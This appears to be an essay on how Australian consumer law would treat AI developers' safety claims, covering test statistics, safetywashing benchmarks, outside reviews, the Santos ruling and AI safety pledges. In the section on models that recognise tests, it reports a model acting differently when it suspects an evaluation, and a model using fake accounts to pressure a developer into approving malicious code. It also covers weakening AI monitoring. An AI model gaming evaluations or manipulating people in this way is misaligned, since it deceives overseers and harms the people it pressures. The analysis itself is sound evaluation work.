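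A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But 1,000 tests can easily miss lower rates that would still worry a parent. A model that failed in one of every 1,000 conversations on average would produce about 1,000 failures in a million and still have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

The developer could describe its results in several ways:

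| Wording | Do the tests support it? |
|---|---|
| "In 1,000 test conversations with simulated 15-year-olds, it gave no self-harm methods" | Yes |
| "We are 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 300 conversations like these" | Yes, if the conversations were independent and the model behaves the same way outside tests |
| "It fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such conversations" | No; the developer would need about 30,000 clean tests |
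| "It never gives teenagers self-harm methods" | No; a finite number of tests cannot establish "never" |
| "Safe for teens" | No; the developer tested for only one danger |

The first wording is accurate, but it could still mislead depending on where it appears. Families who see "no self-harm methods in 1,000 tests" in large type on a page meant for them may think the AI never provides such methods.

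A claimant could not win just by pointing to 3,000 failures that may not exist. One genuine failure would be enough if the developer had claimed "never". If it had claimed "fewer than 1 in 10,000", the claimant could argue that 1,000 tests did not give the developer good grounds for that figure.

The calculation assumes that the tests were independent. If the testers wrote 20 questions and reworded each one 50 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the developer effectively has only 20 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 14%. A result with no failures is also less convincing if the developer found failures earlier, fixed them and asked the same questions again, because the fixes may work only on those questions.

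Choosing which results to publish can distort them further. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.3%, and the developer runs 14 batches of 1,000 tests. It has roughly an even chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, and it could publish that batch without the rest.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

Running many tests does not help if they measure the wrong thing. Many developers report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure something different from general ability. They used "safetywashing" more narrowly than Scholl, to mean presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

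They first gave each model a single score for ability. They took its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put these on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most from one model to another. Among the 26 chat models, this combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 on it, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

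The researchers then ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the ability ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and 0% would mean they had no consistent relationship.

Scores on two tests of "alignment" were highly correlated with ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 40% as low. Scores on both tests also rose with the computing power used in training, with correlations of 79.8% and 61.5%. A developer could therefore expect a better "alignment" score just from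 training a bigger model.

If a developer called a model "our safest yet" because of its MT-Bench score, the score might be accurate and still not support the claim. It would be good evidence that the grader preferred the model's answers, but a buyer who reads "safest" expects evidence about harm.

However, a high correlation does not prove that a benchmark is useless. More capable models may cause fewer accidents because they make fewer mistakes, although they could also do more damage if used maliciously. Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark is good. The study dates from 2024, so its exact percentages may not hold for current models, but an expert witness could still use its method to ask whether the developer's chosen score would have risen without any safety work.

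Later evidence suggests that a more capable model could also get a better safety score because it may be better at detecting that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit does not change how fast trees grow, but some products subject to emissions rules have behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised laboratory tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. An AI model can behave differently during tests without anyone deliberately programming it to.

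UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on pre-release tests of models. In one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so a developer would cite this kind of test to show that a model can be trusted to act alone.

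A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. In its audits, Anthropic tried to measure whether models acted on it. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that test awareness had shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, the level at which the signs connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

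The missing estimate matters for interpreting the thousand clean conversations. If, pessimistically, the model suspected a test in 960 of them and its behaviour then showed nothing about how it treats real users, the developer would have only 40 informative conversations. With no failures in 40, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 7%, or some 70,000 failures in a million conversations. If suspicion made no difference, the limit would still be 0.3%. The 96% figure comes from a different kind of test. AISI did not measure conversations with teenagers, so the figure may not apply to them. But the developer's evidence can depend heavily on whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour, which its test results may not show.

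Test awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its own records, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation might take risks it would avoid with a real customer. So a developer cannot correct for awareness just by lowering the model's score.

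The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. During the AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The claim that a newer model did better in this test is true either way, but the claim that it is safer needs more support, because the newer models may only have become better at recognising the test.

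A developer can gather such support by running the same tests with and without clues that they are tests, or by looking for similar failures in ordinary use, and publishing the difference. If behaviour stays the same, the model's awareness of being tested matters much less. A developer that has not checked should at least avoid implying that its test results show how the model behaves with customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment. A company would struggle to call that limitation trivial in court after warning specialists about it.

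Developers can also monitor models in use, often by having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. This gives them evidence that does not depend on a staged test, but it too is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the AISI article, found that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A claim such as "we detect misuse" therefore needs evidence about the monitor as well as the model.

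### Outside reviewers as the nearest thing to certification

A business can hire an accredited auditor to check its emissions figures against a published standard. An AI developer can get a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not establish that any model is safe. The closest equivalent to an emissions audit for a model is a review by outsiders who have access to the model and can publish what they find.

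On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said that evaluators needed expertise and independence, so they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

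METR is partly independent of AI developers. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, but according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free usage. An evaluator that displeased a developer could lose both. A climate auditor also depends on the client, who pays for the audit, but can usually find other clients.

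Four METR publications from 2026 show how much the terms can vary. The earliest, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, came from a pilot with four developers. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under terms that predated the new arrangement. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026).

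| METR publication | What the developer could do | What readers learn about changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers | Withdraw at any time; remove or anonymise its non-public information | METR mentioned removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| October review of Anthropic's risk report | Veto publication or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions |
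| November assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Remove non-public information | METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it |
| November summary of tests on Mythos 5.2 | Review and edit METR's draft | METR described the arrangement and approved the final text |

Under the redaction terms, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk from the November assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said this was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind that estimate.

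As substantiation, this is weaker than a published audit but much stronger than the developer's word. METR saw the evidence, told readers that some had been removed, and warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A developer that quoted the conclusion without those qualifications would leave out something its readers could reasonably expect to know.

METR has also been willing to disagree. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". A court assessing an opinion would similarly ask whether it had adequate support. METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, METR agreed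 that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These reviews still lack the fixed standard that a certificate normally has, which another reviewer could apply and expect to get the same answer. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, but the evaluators' results will not be comparable unless they agree on what to measure.

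A developer that advertises an outside review should therefore name what the reviewer examined. "METR agreed that catastrophic risk from our July models was low" would be accurate, though the developer would need to include the reservation about the warning threshold alongside it. "Independently assessed by METR" on a page about parental controls would be much riskier. METR's assessments covered catastrophic harm and the automation of AI research, but a parent would probably assume that METR had tested how the chatbot talks to children.

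## Promises and forecasts in safety frameworks

Tests and outside reviews provide evidence about models that already exist, but much of a safety framework concerns models that nobody has built yet. Under section 4 of the ACL, whether a statement about those future models is misleading depends on what the company knew when it made the statement.

### How section 4 works

Section 4 applies to statements about a "future matter", which courts use to mean a promise, forecast, prediction or similar statement about something that will only happen later. It also covers a company's own future acts, including "refusing to do" something, according to the text reproduced in Australian Contract Law's *Misleading representations with respect to future matters*. A developer's promise not to release a model that fails its tests is therefore a statement about a future matter.

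Section 4 treats a promise or forecast as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it. The section does not ban anything by itself, so a claimant has to rely on section 18 or another provision. Section 4 is meant to make the case easier to prove, because somebody let down by a promise can rarely show what the company knew when it made the promise. The court therefore assumes that the company had no reasonable grounds unless there is evidence that it did.

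Under subsection (3), the company has to bring some evidence that it had reasonable grounds, and the court weighs that evidence with everything else, but the company does not take on the burden of proof. A single memo from the safety team might be enough to remove the assumption against a developer, but the court could still find that the memo was a poor basis for the promise. Lawyers sometimes overstate this rule. Ashurst's *Federal Court sets the standard for corporate climate commitments* tells businesses that they must prove their reasonable grounds, and Bednall (2026), in *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*, writes that the company has to establish them.

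A statement made on reasonable grounds can still be unlawful. "We will keep testing every model for child safety" may be a well-founded promise, but it also implies that the developer already tests every model. If the developer doesn't, the statement is misleading about its current practice.

In the Santos case, the Federal Court of Australia collected several earlier rulings on what counts as reasonable grounds. Suppose a developer announces in January that, from July, outside experts will test each of its new models before release.

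The court would look at what the developer knew in January. Under a 2018 ruling against ACM Group, a company has reasonable grounds for a statement if it knows facts that would give a reasonable person a basis for making it. The company's own confidence does not count. A signed contract with a testing company would probably be enough, even if the testing company went bankrupt in June. Later events can still help a court assess how likely the promise was to come true. If the developer had not contacted a single tester by July, a judge might conclude that it never had a plan.

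Under the 2015 Dateline ruling, being right by luck is no defence. If the developer had made no arrangements in January but happened to find testers in June, it would have kept its promise, but the January statement would still have lacked reasonable grounds.

A developer that qualifies a promise has less to support. It would need much weaker grounds for saying "We hope to have outside experts test most new models from July, if we can agree terms" than for the original promise. In Husseini v Girchow Enterprises (2024), the judges added that if a company makes clear that it has no reasonable grounds for a prediction, its conduct as a whole might not mislead anyone.

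A careful process helps show that a forecast was reasonable, but does not prove it. In a 2022 case against the mining company Iluka, Justice Jagot pointed out that a reasonable process can produce an unreasonable forecast, and vice versa. But if qualified and well-informed people did their best to be accurate, a court would need a specific reason to conclude that they had all got it wrong.

### How Santos defended its climate targets

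In December 2020, Santos announced that it would cut its emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. The targets covered Santos's own operations and the energy it bought, but not the gas its customers burned.

Santos argued that these were not future matters, because it had told investors only that it had set a target and had a strategy for pursuing it, which were both facts about the present. Justice Markovic disagreed. She regarded Santos's claim to have "a plan to achieve net zero by 2040" as a statement about where the company expected its emissions to be in that year. This made little practical difference in the case, because Santos accepted that it had implied it had reasonable grounds. But her reasoning would make it hard for an AI developer to argue that a published commitment to stop training dangerous models describes only its current policy.

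Justice Markovic then considered how much Santos had promised in setting the targets. Its chief executive, Kevin Gallagher, had called the plan "realistic" and "doable" and contrasted it with competitors' mere aspirations. The shareholder group said that such confident language needed strong support. The judge thought investors would take it to mean that Santos had a real possibility of reaching the targets if markets, technology and regulation developed as the company expected. Santos's chart of the plan used paler colours for later years, and the text described some projects only as "potential". In the judge's view, investors would not have assumed that Santos had carried out a detailed economic analysis of many possible futures.

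Both sides relied on a business strategy expert, Professor Collis. He said no company can specify years in advance exactly what it will do, and that long-range environmental targets depend on many things outside its control. But he also said a thorough strategy review usually takes at least four or five months, and he accepted that a company still has to examine the assumptions behind a long-term plan.

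The group's most striking evidence concerned Santos's assumption that its emissions would stay at 5.9 million tonnes a year from 2025 to 2040 while it produced the equivalent of 120 million barrels of oil a year. The group calculated from the company's planning data that Santos would emit that much in 2030 while producing only about 103 million barrels. It called the result absurd, because the extra 17 million barrels seemed to produce no emissions. Gallagher had ordered the 120 million figure in an email late on 11 August 2020. The next day Ying Luo, who was preparing the slides for the board, told a colleague that the flat emissions figures had "effectively no basis".

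Justice Markovic accepted Santos's explanation that Luo had meant the planning data did not support the figures. Staff updated that data only once a year, and executives could make new decisions in between. Santos could also choose to develop cleaner fields. Its existing projects were expected to release 52–55 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel in the late 2020s, compared with 27–36 kilograms for its possible new projects. Even at those lower rates, an extra 17 million barrels would add roughly 460,000 to 610,000 tonnes a year. The assumption therefore worked only if Santos also replaced some production from its dirtier fields, which the judge found it intended to do.

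Gallagher did not give evidence. The judge refused to hold this against Santos, because a company can rely on what its other employees knew, and two senior executives had explained the reasoning.

Santos developed the 2040 target in less than eleven weeks, between a meeting on 18 September and the announcement on 1 December. That was well short of Professor Collis's four or five months, but the judge saw the targets as the result of work that had begun in 2016. The largest planned reduction, 2.5 million tonnes a year, depended on a hydrogen business that did not yet exist. The shareholder group called this part "almost pure speculation". According to Ashurst, the judge relied on market studies, government documents and expert evidence in finding that Santos had not "plucked figures out of the air".

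These findings might be overturned on appeal. The shareholder group appealed on 17 March 2026, according to Turnbull, Button and colleagues in *ACCR v Santos*. Its chief executive, Brynn O'Brien, complained that the judgment set the standard for climate commitments well below what investors expect, according to Capital Brief's *ACCR to appeal Federal Court judgment on Santos ruling*.

If the decision stands, a leaked message in which a safety researcher calls a forecast baseless will not be enough to win a case against an AI developer. But Santos could point to the cleaner fields, which its planning data had left out. A chief executive who overrules the safety team would need a similar reason for doing so.

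### Four kinds of commitment

Safety frameworks and the announcements around them mix several kinds of commitment. OpenAI made two kinds in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the work a share of its computing power and set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years.

| Kind | Example | What the developer needs when it publishes |
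|---|---|---|
| Firm promise | OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured | Control of the computers, a decision to use them this way and a workable plan |
| Conditional promise | Meta's commitment to stop developing a model if it finds certain catastrophic risks that it cannot reduce enough | A way to find those risks, and the ability and intention to stop |
| Present policy | "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release" (invented) | An existing practice, and a basis for expecting it to continue |
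| Aspiration | OpenAI's four-year goal | A genuine aim, and some reason to think it is achievable |

The Santos decision gives the most protection to aspirations. OpenAI, for example, called its four-year goal "incredibly ambitious" and warned that it might fail. Readers would know that nobody can guarantee a scientific breakthrough by a set date, just as Santos's investors knew that nobody could guarantee a market for hydrogen.

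A company has more control over whether it keeps a promise about its own conduct than over whether it meets a target that depends on others. Santos needed customers, pipelines and new regulations to reach its 2040 target, but OpenAI's managers decided who used its computers. Readers can reasonably expect a promise like OpenAI's to be more reliable, so a court should be less willing to accept the ordinary uncertainty of a long-term plan as an excuse for breaking it.

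Conditional promises are the hardest to assess because the condition may never arise. Meta's commitment to stop depends on Meta finding a danger. If it had no test that could detect the danger, it could keep the promise without protecting anyone. A reader would probably assume that the company intended to look for the danger, so the lack of a suitable test would be good evidence that the promise lacked reasonable grounds. The same would be true if nobody at the company had the authority to stop a training run.

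### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. It described its new Superalignment team as its main bet in basic research, but expected many other teams to contribute.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it that month. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team's work. They said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers regularly refused its requests for more. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

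These figures may be shares of different totals. The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. Giving the team a small share of the later total would therefore not by itself show that OpenAI had broken the pledge, though Kahn's sources did compare the team's share with the July 2023 amount.

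The pledge was also unclear about timing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. If the last was intended, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to fulfil the pledge. But a researcher who joined because of the announcement is unlikely to have expected to wait three years for most of the computing power.

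A court would treat the pledge as a statement about a future matter and ask what OpenAI had decided by 5 July 2023. A budget, or a calculation of what 20% meant in practice, would be useful evidence. If the company had neither, it would have difficulty defending the pledge, even if its leaders meant what they said. The team's confusion suggests that there was no detailed plan, but executives may have had one that they did not share.

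The timing of the shortages also matters. Five of Kahn's sources said they got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. If the shortages resulted mainly from that dispute, OpenAI might have had good grounds for the pledge in July and changed its priorities later. But one source said the problems had been there from the beginning, which would fit much better with a claim that the pledge never had a proper basis.

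OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. That summer, several senators asked about the pledge in a letter published by the US Senate. Altman then wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the company was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI told the senators that it had always intended the pledge to cover the whole company and was still honouring it.

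Altman's reply may be easier to challenge than the pledge. In July 2023, OpenAI offered the computing power for superintelligence alignment and described its work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. Altman described a broader commitment. His post also left out the words "secured to date", so readers might have thought he meant 20% of everything OpenAI had in 2024. What OpenAI said the year before is a question of fact, which a judge could decide by comparing the two texts, without using section 4.

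A claimant would still have to show that these statements were made in trade or commerce. The July announcement was partly a job advertisement. That may help, because section 31 of the ACL separately bans conduct that is liable to mislead people seeking work. An Australian engineer who turned down another job to join the team would have a stronger case than a ChatGPT user who never read the announcement.

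### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and listed the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its models became more dangerous before the protections were ready. The company presented this conditional promise as a limit on its own commercial ambitions.

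The policy has changed several times. In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the security requirements for the third level, ASL-3, so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might try to steal a model. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections. Version 3, in February 2026, made much larger changes. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while others continued would not have helped anyone.

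Neither revision shows that the original promise was misleading. A court would ask whether Anthropic had reasonable grounds in 2023 to say that it would pause. Evidence that the company had planned for a pause and that its directors had understood the consequences would help its defence. A claimant might argue that Anthropic could already foresee that its competitors would not wait, so its reason for abandoning the promise already applied in 2023. That is a serious argument, but a company can sincerely and reasonably expect to accept the consequences of a pause and later find them too severe. The policy also provided for revisions, so careful readers knew that it might change.

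Anthropic published the 2025 revision, so it could accurately say that Claude Opus 4 met the current ASL-3 standard. But a business customer who had studied the earlier version might have thought "ASL-3" still included protection against sophisticated insiders. A developer that changes the definition of a term its customers already know should say so wherever it relies on the term, especially if it made the change only days earlier.

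### xAI's late framework

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, made a smaller promise that is easier to assess. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that it would release a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that the deadline, 10 May, had passed without any acknowledgement on the company's official channels. xAI published the new framework in August.

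xAI made a firm promise, with a deadline, about a document it could write itself. Missing the deadline did not automatically breach the ACL, because people often have good reasons to expect to finish on time and still finish late. The outcome would depend on whether xAI had assigned anyone to the work in February and whether three months was realistic. If no one was assigned and three months was unrealistic, the promise probably lacked reasonable grounds.

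The harm would be harder to identify. Few people choose a chatbot based on when its developer will publish its next policy document. A business customer that had postponed its own safety review until the framework appeared might have been inconvenienced, but a regulator would probably have more important cases to bring.

### When an old policy becomes misleading

Companies may change their policies. Section 4 does not turn a published policy into a contract, and Justice Markovic accepted that reasonable investors expect long-term plans to change. The risk arises when a developer no longer intends to follow a policy but leaves it published.

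In the Husseini case, the judges recognised that a company's later conduct may show that it "no longer has reasonable grounds for maintaining" a statement. Suppose a developer promises in January to delay any model that fails its cyberattack tests. In June its executives decide to release the next model whatever the results, but they do not publish a new policy until September. Although the January promise may have been proper when it was made, customers who read the policy on the company's website between June and September are relying on a promise that the company has already decided not to keep.

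No fixed number of days separates a reasonable delay from a misleading one. Executives need some time to agree on new wording, but they can add a notice to a web page within an hour. Clorox's reason for delaying its new packaging was that it had already printed the old version. That reason would not help a company whose policy exists only online.

Replacing the main document may not be enough either, because developers also mention their frameworks in system cards, sales presentations and answers to customers' questions. If a salesperson tells a bank in October that the company "will delay any model that fails", the September revision on the website does not make that statement true. Old versions are harmless, and useful to researchers, if the developer dates them and marks them as replaced.

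The announcement of a new policy can also mislead. A developer that removes a promise to pause and calls the result "a stronger framework" is comparing the two versions. That claim might be defensible if the developer added other protections, but the announcement should also mention the removal. Readers who see only the word "stronger" would not expect the company to have dropped its best-known commitment.

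### Whether developers would promise less

Santos argued that holding it liable would discourage companies from publishing ambitious plans. The shareholder group replied that the court's job was to enforce the law so that people received reliable information, and that companies that prepared their plans diligently and announced them honestly had nothing to fear.

Both arguments have some force when applied to AI. Developers would be foolish to promise anything difficult if courts punished every broken promise, but under section 4 a company with a proper basis for its promise can fail to keep it without breaching the law. Schoff, Noble and Barrese (2026) emphasise in *Greenwashing under scrutiny* that targets need reasonable grounds, not absolute certainty. The promises most at risk are those a company makes with little idea of how it will keep them, and the public would lose little if developers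 stopped making them.

The burden of defending a case is a better reason for concern. The Santos case took four and a half years and 15 days of hearings, and Santos had to explain its internal emails to a judge even though it won. A cautious lawyer at an AI company might respond by changing "we will" to "we aim to" throughout the framework. Customers would then learn less about what the company planned to do, and researchers would find it harder to notice when it did something else.

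Courts can limit this effect by not demanding too much evidence for distant goals. In the Santos ruling, Justice Markovic accepted a target that was 20 years away because investors understood how uncertain it was. Bednall contrasts this ruling with ASIC's guidance that financial forecasts more than two years ahead are unlikely to have a reasonable basis. If judges applied a similar rule to AI, few long-term safety plans would satisfy it.

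California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, so they cannot avoid the problem by publishing nothing, but they can choose how specific to be. OpenAI could have made its 2023 pledge much safer legally, and more useful, by stating how many hours of computing time it had budgeted for the first year, which teams could use them and when it would report the result.

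## Who could bring a case in Australia, and what they would need

A developer that publishes a misleading promise or test result faces no consequences under the ACL until somebody sues. Six kinds of plaintiff might sue.

| Plaintiff | What it could win | Must it show loss? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCC | Penalties, injunctions, corrective notices, compensation for consumers | Only for compensation | It has many other cases to choose from |
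| ASIC | Penalties, injunctions and similar orders | Only for compensation | The claim must relate to a financial product or service |
| Competitor | An injunction, damages for lost sales | Only for damages | The defendant can attack its safety claims in return |
| Advocacy group | An injunction or declaration | No | If it loses, it will probably have to pay most of the developer's costs as well as its own |
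| Customers in a class action | Damages or refunds | Yes | Proving that the claim changed what they bought |
| Investors in a class action | Damages | Yes | Proving that the claim affected the share price |

### What the regulators could win

The ACCC can ask a court to ban a claim, make the developer publish a correction and impose a penalty, without showing that anybody lost money. But section 18 carries no civil penalty, so to get one the ACCC would also have to prove a breach of a provision that does, such as section 29, 33 or 34. The ACCC could seek a penalty if, for example, a developer falsely told parents that its chatbot blocked self-harm content. An unfounded promise to stop training dangerous models may breach only section 18, in which case the court could order the developer to withdraw the promise and correct the record, but could not impose a penalty.

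If the court cannot work out what a company gained from a breach, the maximum penalty is now A$100 million or 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach, whichever is greater. The court counts at least 12 months of turnover.

Suppose a developer sells A$600 million of services a year in Australia and leaves a false safety claim online for a year, and nobody can tell how many customers subscribed because of it. The court would then use turnover, and the maximum penalty would be 30% of A$600 million, or A$180 million. If the claim stayed up for two years, the maximum would be A$360 million. For a developer with annual sales of A$200 million, 30% of one year's turnover is A$60 million, so the A$100 million figure would apply.

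Adjusted turnover covers most of a corporate group's Australian sales, whatever the product, so Google's would include advertising as well as Gemini. Actual penalties, such as Clorox's A$8.25 million, are usually far below the maximum, and the money goes to the government, not to customers.

ASIC could act if a safety claim affected people's investments. So far its public warnings about AI have concerned fraud. Taylor and colleagues report that in August 2025 it named AI-washing among the top five online investment scam trends it was targeting and told consumers not to believe claims that an investment was "safe". ASIC may be less likely to pursue a frontier developer than a fund manager that advertises a "responsible AI fund" without checking the companies in it. It has already won a similar case against Vanguard.

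### Competitors and campaigners

A rival developer would be well equipped to sue because it employs people who can test the other company's model. It could claim damages for lost sales even though customers were the ones misled, as a drug company did against Pfizer in 1992. To win damages, it would have to show that customers had switched because of the safety claim rather than price or quality, so an injunction might be more realistic.

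Competitors still have reasons not to sue. A developer that sues a rival over the phrase "our safest model" gives the rival a reason to examine every comparison on the developer's own website. If the developer wants the court to stop the rival from using the phrase before trial, it normally has to promise to compensate the rival if the case fails. The ACCC does not have to make that promise.

Anyone may ask for an injunction under the ACL, including people with no financial interest in the dispute. The High Court upheld that rule in 2000, in a case that a company called Truth About Motorways brought over traffic forecasts for a Sydney toll road. A group concerned about AI could therefore challenge a safety claim without finding a customer who had lost money.

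The greater difficulty is paying for the case. ACCR, the shareholder group that sued Santos, went through three weeks of hearings in late 2024. It lost, and the judge ordered it to pay Santos's costs. Such an order usually covers much, but not all, of the winner's legal bill. ACCR had not claimed damages, so it had no prospect of a payout to offset that risk. It said the ruling "puts an enormous burden on investors" to work out what companies' ambiguous statements mean.

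The Federal Court can cap the costs that one side may recover from the other, and a campaign group could limit its risk by asking for a cap early in the case. The group could also choose a narrower dispute that needs less evidence. ACCR's case required evidence about hydrogen, corporate planning and investors' knowledge. A group that sued over the sentence "our chatbot never gives teenagers self-harm methods" might need only one well-documented conversation in which the chatbot did so.

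### Customers and investors

Seven or more people with similar claims can bring a class action in the Federal Court. Everyone who fits the group's description is included unless they opt out. The lead plaintiff risks having to pay the other side's costs, but ordinary members do not. A litigation funding company often backs the lead plaintiff in return for a share of the proceeds.

Customers have six years to sue and must show that they lost something because of the misleading conduct. Suppose a family pays A$30 a month for a chatbot advertised as "safe for teens", and would otherwise have bought a similar one for A$20. If the claim is false, the family has lost A$120 over a year. Few families would sue over that amount, but 200,000 families in the same position would have lost A$24 million in total.

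The developer would reply that many of those families chose its chatbot because it gave better answers, and that people who used a free version paid nothing. According to Taylor and colleagues, the ACCC has observed that consumers pay more for products said to have advanced AI capabilities. Lawyers for the families would need similar evidence that people pay more for safety.

Section 137C of the Competition and Consumer Act generally prevents people from recovering damages for death or personal injury through a claim about misleading conduct. A family whose child came to serious harm might therefore get its subscription fees back, but it would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or the ACL's rules on defective goods, to recover the cost of treatment. So damages for misleading conduct may be more useful to a business that paid too much for a chatbot than to people injured by a dangerous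 one.

Investors usually argue that a false statement kept the share price too high and that they lost money when the truth came out. Class action firms are already looking at software companies that may have overstated their AI tools, according to a *Sydney Morning Herald* article on the software company Atlassian cited by Taylor and colleagues. But a company can mislead investors without causing them a loss. In 2019 a Federal Court judge found that the retailer Myer had misled the market about its expected profit, but that the shareholders had not proved a loss because the share price already reflected doubts about the forecast. An AI developer could make the same argument if analysts never believed its assurances.

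Taylor and colleagues also warn of "piggyback" class actions, which customers or investors bring after a regulator has won. These are cheaper and less risky for the claimants because they can use the court's earlier findings as evidence, which the developer must then rebut. A successful ACCC case over a popular chatbot could therefore cost its developer much more than the penalty.

### Getting hold of the evidence

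Whoever sues has to prove that a statement about present facts was misleading, because section 4's assumption against the company applies only to promises and forecasts. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means the judge must find the claimant's version more likely than not to be true.

This standard differs from the one scientists commonly use. Suppose a developer tells customers that its chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 300 conversations about self-harm, because it found no failures in 1,000 tests. An independent expert rereads the transcripts and finds six failures. The best estimate of the failure rate is now 0.6%, nearly twice the advertised limit. Bad luck could explain the result, since a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 300 would produce six or more failures in about 12% of such tests. A statistician who insisted on 95% confidence would call the evidence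 inconclusive, but a judge could reasonably find that the claim was probably false. If the ACCC sought a penalty, the judge would look for stronger proof, because courts take the seriousness of an allegation into account.

The expert could not have found those six failures without the transcripts. The ACCC has two ways to demand them. One is a substantiation notice, which gives a business 21 days to provide information or documents that could support a claim it has made while promoting goods or services. The business may choose what to send and has no duty to include evidence that contradicts the claim, so a developer could answer a notice about "safe for teens" with only its best set of results. A poor answer gives the ACCC a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that the claim was misleading.

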